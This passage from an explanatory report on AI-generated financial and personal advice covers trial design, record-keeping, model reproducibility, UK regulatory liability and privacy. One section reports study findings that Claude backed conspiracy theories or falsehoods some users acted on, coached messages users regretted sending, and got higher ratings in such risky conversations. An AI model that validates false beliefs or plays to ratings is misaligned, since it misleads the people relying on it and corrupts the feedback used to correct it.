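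The safety checks were a poor guide to benefit, since advice can be harmless without being useful. Only 0.09% of GPT-4o's messages contained potentially harmful advice, and a filter replaced those before participants saw them.

Luettgau and colleagues also found that people who followed the advice improved more than people who didn't, but the same was true in the hobby group, so this difference doesn't show that the advice worked. Motivated people may be more likely both to act on suggestions and to feel better, or participants may have reported what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. A company that compared its own users without a control group would probably credit its advice for the difference.

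### How users judge advice before and after acting

Users' ratings are the easiest substitute for a follow-up, and developers train models on them. In *Who's in Charge?*, a study led by Anthropic, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with the company's Claude assistant for ones that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgement or take over personal decisions. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average.

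In about 50 cases, people sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on. Many regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me". In about 50 other cases, people came to believe conspiracy theories or other falsehoods that Claude had supported, and many appeared to act on them, for example by ending relationships. Most of these users kept their beliefs and expressed no regret.

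Asking for a rating after the user has acted would therefore catch only some of the harm. It worked well in the television experiment described earlier because buyers learned whether the screen was 8K. But a saver who wrongly believes that shares always recover could remain delighted with her adviser for years, until a crash from which her shares don't recover.

These cases also can't show how often users regret advice. Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation separately, so they would have missed anyone who regretted a message but never went back to that chat to say so.

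Ratings can also change as people get used to an assistant. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a language model on five consecutive days. Repeated use affected how useful and competent people thought the model was more than tailored answers did. The study measured attitudes and what people disclosed, not whether their relationships improved. A developer who sees ratings change over a week can't assume that the advice got better or worse.

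### Where a randomised trial is feasible

Whether a trial can detect a benefit depends heavily on how common the result is. Suppose a fraction p₁ of people have the result without the advice and p₂ have it with the advice. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of significance, each group needs roughly

7.84 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

people. The pension figures in the table are invented, and the medical ones start from rates close to those in the Kenyan trial.

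| Result of the advice | Change to detect | People needed in total |
|---|---|---|
| Saver claims her employer's pension contribution within six months | 60% to 65% | 2,900 |
| Patient has a treatment failure within 14 days | 2.0% to 1.5% | 22,000 |
| Patient goes to hospital or dies within 14 days | 0.35% to 0.28% | 200,000 |

These totals assume that a lottery assigns each person separately. If it assigns clinicians instead, patients of the same clinician may have similar results, so the trial needs more patients. Agweyu and colleagues planned for 50% more to allow for this. The same increase would raise the middle figure to about 32,000. They decided not to extend their trial to study hospital admissions and deaths because detecting a modest difference could have required more than 100,000 patients.

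A trial is most practical when the result is common, arrives within months and varies from person to person. Advice about tax forms, expensive debts, pension contributions and the treatment of everyday illnesses can meet these conditions. Business advice is harder to test because profits are volatile and the effect may differ between strong and weak firms, so a trial needs enough of each. For personal advice, researchers should measure whether each person's particular problem improved and include a group that doesn't talk to a chatbot at all.

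How quickly a trial reports results also matters, because developers replace models quickly. The Kenyan trial enrolled its first patient in April 2025, and its results appeared in summer 2026. Agweyu and colleagues describe their findings as a benchmark for that time, since newer models may perform differently.

A randomised trial could compare two ways for the assistant to prepare savers for a market fall, though it can't show whether shares will beat cash by 2048. Half the savers could write down what they would do if their balance dropped by 30%, and the other half could receive the usual warning. If markets fell during the trial, the researchers could count how many people in each group sold their shares.

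## Who answers for AI advice years later, and on what record?

A trial can show whether advice helps savers on average, but it can't settle one saver's complaint. If she complains in 2035 about what an assistant told her in 2026, a reviewer has to establish what information the assistant had and what it told her, and then find a company responsible for answering her. Without a record, the reviewer has little evidence beyond her memory and her account balance.

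Sheldon Mills, an executive director of the FCA, led a review of AI in consumer finance for the regulator's board. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) lists what people need to contest AI advice. The customer must be able to recognise that something has gone wrong and have a clear route to complain. The firm needs records that show what happened, and someone must understand the system well enough to explain the result. A pension customer may not recognise the problem for 20 years, and the complaints route, the records and someone who can explain the result must still be available when she does.

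### What the record must hold

Mills divides the data behind an AI system's financial decisions into goal data (its objective and whom it serves), observation data (the information available to it about products, prices and the client's finances) and outcome data (its actions and their results). For the saver's advice, that comes to about six items.

| What to keep | Example | What a reviewer can't tell without it |
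|---|---|---|
| Her facts and questions, word for word | "I'm 45 and I have $100,000 in cash" | Whether she mentioned a house deposit |
| The exact model, its settings and its instructions | The version, the firm's hidden instructions, and anything it remembered from earlier chats | Whether the firm told it to favour certain funds |
| The sources it retrieved | A copy of the page listing the fund's charges | What the charges were that day |
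| The options it considered | The share fund, a blend with bonds, staying in cash | Whether it overlooked a cheaper fund |
| The probabilities it stated | A 12% chance of losing buying power | Whether it warned her |
| What she did | Moved the money in June 2026, sold a third in 2029 | How much of the loss came from her later decisions |

Bakshi and colleagues found that changing one answer about risk can shift the advice considerably, so the exact wording matters. A file note that reads "moderate attitude to risk" would leave out what she typed.

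The alternatives an assistant considered are the easiest part of the record to lose. If a firm asks for them a year later, the assistant will probably produce a sensible list whether or not those alternatives played any part in its advice. The firm should therefore have the assistant write them down when it gives the advice, although even that list may not show what produced the recommendation.

The record of what she did belongs in a separate file, so that a reviewer can grade the advice before learning how it turned out. Storage costs are no obstacle, since a 3,000-word conversation takes up about 20 kilobytes and a million of them would fit on a memory stick.

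The FCA found that some firms had no structured approach to testing and governing their AI tools, which left gaps in documentation, according to The National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026).

### Running the advice again

A transcript is enough to judge what the assistant told the saver. A reviewer may also want to know whether other clients got the same advice, or whether it would have changed if she had needed her money in three years. To find out, the reviewer has to run the model again, which requires the first three items in the table and the model itself.

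It also requires many runs, because a model can give different answers to the same question. If it makes a particular mistake in a fraction p of its answers, the chance of seeing no mistake in n runs is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the mistake occurs in 3% of runs, the chance of 100 clean runs is about 5%. A hundred clean runs are therefore fairly good evidence that the mistake occurs less than 3% of the time. They are no defence if the transcript shows that the saver received a bad answer, but they help a firm decide whether to contact its other clients.

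Once the developer retires the model, a reviewer can do any of this only if the company has kept the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and helps the reviewer use them. Most advanced chatbots run on their developers' computers, so neither the saver nor the firm that advised her ever has a copy.

Mills counted more than 20 releases of frontier models, the most capable of their time, between late 2025 and July 2026, or at least one every two weeks. The 2026 studies described earlier used GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.1. A firm can't count on any of these being available in 2048, although developers don't withdraw a model the day its successor appears. A developer can also update a model without renaming it, so the product's name alone isn't enough to identify which version the saver used.

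A newer model is a poor substitute for the one that gave the advice. It may reason differently, and because of look-ahead bias, a model from 2035 might fault advice from 2026 only because its training data describes a crash in 2029.

Even an archived copy of a model may behave differently if it is run at a different numerical precision, as Jia's tests showed, so the record needs to include the technical settings as well as the weights.

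The most practical answer is for firms to run the tests while the model is available and keep the results. Whenever a firm adopts a model or changes its instructions, it could test it on a standard set of invented clients with different ages, debts and time horizons. The audit by Bakshi and colleagues showed that such tests are cheap. A reviewer in 2048 couldn't run new tests on the old model, but could see what it had advised for clients who needed their money soon. A firm could also use a model whose weights are public and store its own copy, provided it can keep suitable hardware and software working.

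### Who is responsible in Britain

If the saver's adviser is a regulated British firm, it is responsible for the advice however much AI it used. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) says the FCA's guidance covers AI tools that a firm builds, buys, gets as part of another system or gives to staff to support their decisions. Named senior managers must also take reasonable steps to prevent breaches in their areas.

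Firms told Mills that they often can't see or control how a supplier's model behaves. That doesn't excuse them, but it gives them a good reason to demand contracts that require suppliers to provide version numbers and notice of model changes. Otherwise, a firm could have to defend advice from a system it can no longer identify.

If the saver asks a general-purpose chatbot, she is in a much weaker position. The FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* states that such chatbots aren't regulated and that users aren't covered if things go wrong, though a tool built specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within the FCA's remit. Whether she can take a complaint to the ombudsman could therefore depend on which tool she used, even if the recommendation was identical.

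Between these two cases are services that combine an AI interface with regulated firms. Mills suggests who might be liable in each.

| How she gets help | Who might be liable |
|---|---|
| Her bank's own app | The bank |
| An AI app linked to financial firms | The financial firm, and the AI company for its part as intermediary |
| The assistant built into her phone | Mainly the financial firm, though the phone platform may share liability |
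| A comparison service | The service for the choice of provider, the provider for carrying it out |
| An AI agent she chose herself | The saver for the choice of provider, the provider for carrying it out |

An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as moving money, as well as answering questions. As the last row shows, if the saver's own agent picks a bad fund and the provider correctly carries out the purchase, she may have nobody else to hold responsible.

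The boundary is also less certain than the FCA's plain statement suggests. Regulated advice involves a personal recommendation based on someone's circumstances, and an assistant that tells a 45-year-old to move her $100,000 into a share fund comes very close to that. Regulation also depends on whether a company carries on a specified activity "by way of business", and Mills wants legal experts to examine how that test applies to general-purpose tools.

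If the ombudsman can't help a saver, she could still go to court. She would have to sue the company behind the AI system, because the system itself has no legal personality. Mills thinks consumer protection law may help in some cases, but cites a 2025 Law Commission paper that found the law's effectiveness depended on the context. The company would also have to still exist when she sued. The Financial Services Compensation Scheme may compensate clients of a regulated adviser that has failed, but it doesn't cover a chatbot's advice.

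### What people believe about their protection

Many users overestimate how well they are protected if AI financial advice goes wrong. In July 2026 the FCA surveyed 666 people aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or would consider buying some within a year. Of these, 44% wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information was regulated, and 32% wrongly expected compensation from the ombudsman or the compensation scheme if the advice went wrong. The sample does not represent the general public.

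Mills used a broader survey of 5,026 people with bank accounts. Only 40% correctly said they would have no formal recourse if they acted on financial advice from a general-purpose tool. The other 60% includes both people who didn't know and people who thought they had protection.

The FCA wants AI companies to display clear disclaimers. These could correct mistaken beliefs about compensation, but they may not change what people do. In the FCA's survey, 73% knew that AI can give inaccurate information, while 38% thought it was fine to make an investment decision based solely on AI. Those figures total 111%, so at least 11% of respondents held both views.

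### The FCA's response so far

In July 2026, Mills recommended that the FCA complete a review of general-purpose chatbots that fall outside its rules within three to six months. Under the recommendation, the FCA would then decide whether to change its guidance, ask the government to widen its remit, or change nothing. By late November the FCA did not appear to have published such a review, though the six months run until 6 January 2027.

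According to The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told MPs on 13 October that the regulator wasn't seeking new powers over AI yet. He accepted that the boundary of its remit may eventually have to move, but regarded that as a question for society and Parliament.

Six days later, his colleague Rusu (2026) set out the FCA's response to the review in *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*. COVER's *AI blurring the line between regulated and unregulated financial advice* quotes her as saying that the answer was "not simply to expand our remit, but to make the existing boundary clearer". The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that the FCA is building six of Mills's seven recommendations into its current work, with more emphasis on testing and monitoring than on further consultation.

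The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 24 November, addresses technology companies and social media platforms as well as financial firms. According to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, the FCA warned that a company can't avoid the need for authorisation by calling itself a technology provider. Whether it needs authorisation depends on what its agent does, and giving financial advice, promoting investments or making payments may each require permission. The FCA said it would use its powers against companies that offer regulated services without authorisation.

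Meta launched its Muse agent in Britain the same week. Cyprus Mail's *UK financial watchdog warns tech firms over AI agents offering financial services* (2026) reports that the British version can renew car insurance and make purchases but, unlike the American one, can't read users' bank balances or investment holdings to give personalised guidance. Meta says it wants to connect Muse to British banks after speaking to regulators and obtaining any licences it needs.

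Britain relies on each regulator to apply its existing rules to AI, whereas the European Union has an AI law that applies across the whole economy. Mills explains that this law adds duties for high-risk uses, such as credit scoring and some insurance underwriting, on top of existing financial rules. The EU's approach offers more certainty about the uses the law lists, but investment advice isn't among Mills's examples, so a European saver shouldn't assume that the AI law protects her when a chatbot recommends a fund.

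### Should the rules cover chatbots?

The first argument for extending regulation is that many people already use these tools. Mills estimates that about 9 million British adults have put financial questions to general-purpose AI apps. If such an app started taking payments from fund companies, it could rank their funds higher without the user noticing. The suitability rules would not require it to ask about the user's debts or keep a record of its advice. Debt advisers told the review about people who had received wrong information from chatbots and were hard to steer back to a safer course. These accounts are only anecdotal, but nobody keeps a file of complaints from which to count such cases.

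Regulated firms also say the current rules are unfair to them, because they can't offer similar personalised help without taking on duties that AI companies avoid. They have a commercial interest in saying so, but they are right that the duties differ.

The main argument against imposing full suitability duties on AI developers is that people could lose useful help. Few people in Britain get regulated advice, and about £300 billion sits in low-interest accounts. A developer facing these duties might stop its chatbot from answering questions about pensions. The duties would also be awkward to apply when someone asks a one-line question and doesn't want to describe her finances.

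The effect of regulation therefore depends largely on how developers would react. Suppose 1,000 savers consult a chatbot, which gives 900 of them sound advice worth £5,000 each and 100 of them bad advice that costs £20,000 each. The group gains £2.5 million. If regulation made the developer refuse all such questions, the savers would lose that gain. If it made the developer prevent half of the bad advice and compensate everyone who received the rest, the savers would gain more than £2.5 million as long as the chatbot still gave at least 56% of its sound answers. These figures are invented, but the FCA's review could try to estimate the real ones.

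Muse is early evidence that companies withhold features when they are unsure of the rules, but it is only one product, and Meta presents the restriction as temporary.

Parliament also has options between full regulation and none. Mills points to the Designated Activities Regime, under which the Treasury can bring a particular activity under FCA rules without requiring full authorisation. The government could use it to require any AI company that makes personal investment recommendations to disclose payments from providers and let users download a complete record. The saver would still have no right to compensation, but she would have evidence. Developers should also be much less likely to stop answering than they would be under full suitability duties.

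### Long records and privacy

A conversation about a pension can reveal a person's income, illnesses, divorce and fear of losing her job. Mills found that 68% of consumers worried about misuse of their personal and financial data, and 67% about a lack of protection if something went wrong. These concerns conflict because the record that would help the saver in 2048 could also leak in 2031.

The FCA notes that British data protection law, which the Information Commissioner supervises, applies to AI. That law bars companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it. A firm can reasonably say it needs the record for as long as the client can complain, which in the saver's case could be until 2051. The proposed ten-year limit on complaints would weaken that justification after 2036, unless an exception for pensions applied to her.

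Firms can reduce the conflict by splitting the record. The model's version, its general instructions and its test results contain nothing about the saver, so a firm can keep them indefinitely. Only her own messages, the reply and her later decisions need protection. The firm could encrypt those, open them only for a complaint or an authorised review, and delete them when her right to complain ends.

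The saver could instead keep the conversation while the firm keeps only a hash, a short code calculated from the file. Changing a single word would change the code, so neither side could alter the conversation unnoticed. But many people will lose a file over 22 years, and a firm that deletes its copies can't look for faults in the advice across its clients. Keeping a sample of conversations without names would help, though a client's age, employer and savings may be enough to identify her.

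Keeping the full record of a personal pension recommendation until the right to complain ends seems better than deleting it early, because the client can't reconstruct it later. The case for keeping the record is weaker for a casual question about how bonds work. A saver who uses a general-purpose chatbot shouldn't rely on the company to keep the conversation. She can save a copy herself, with the date and the name of the model, since a court claim would be very hard to prove without one.
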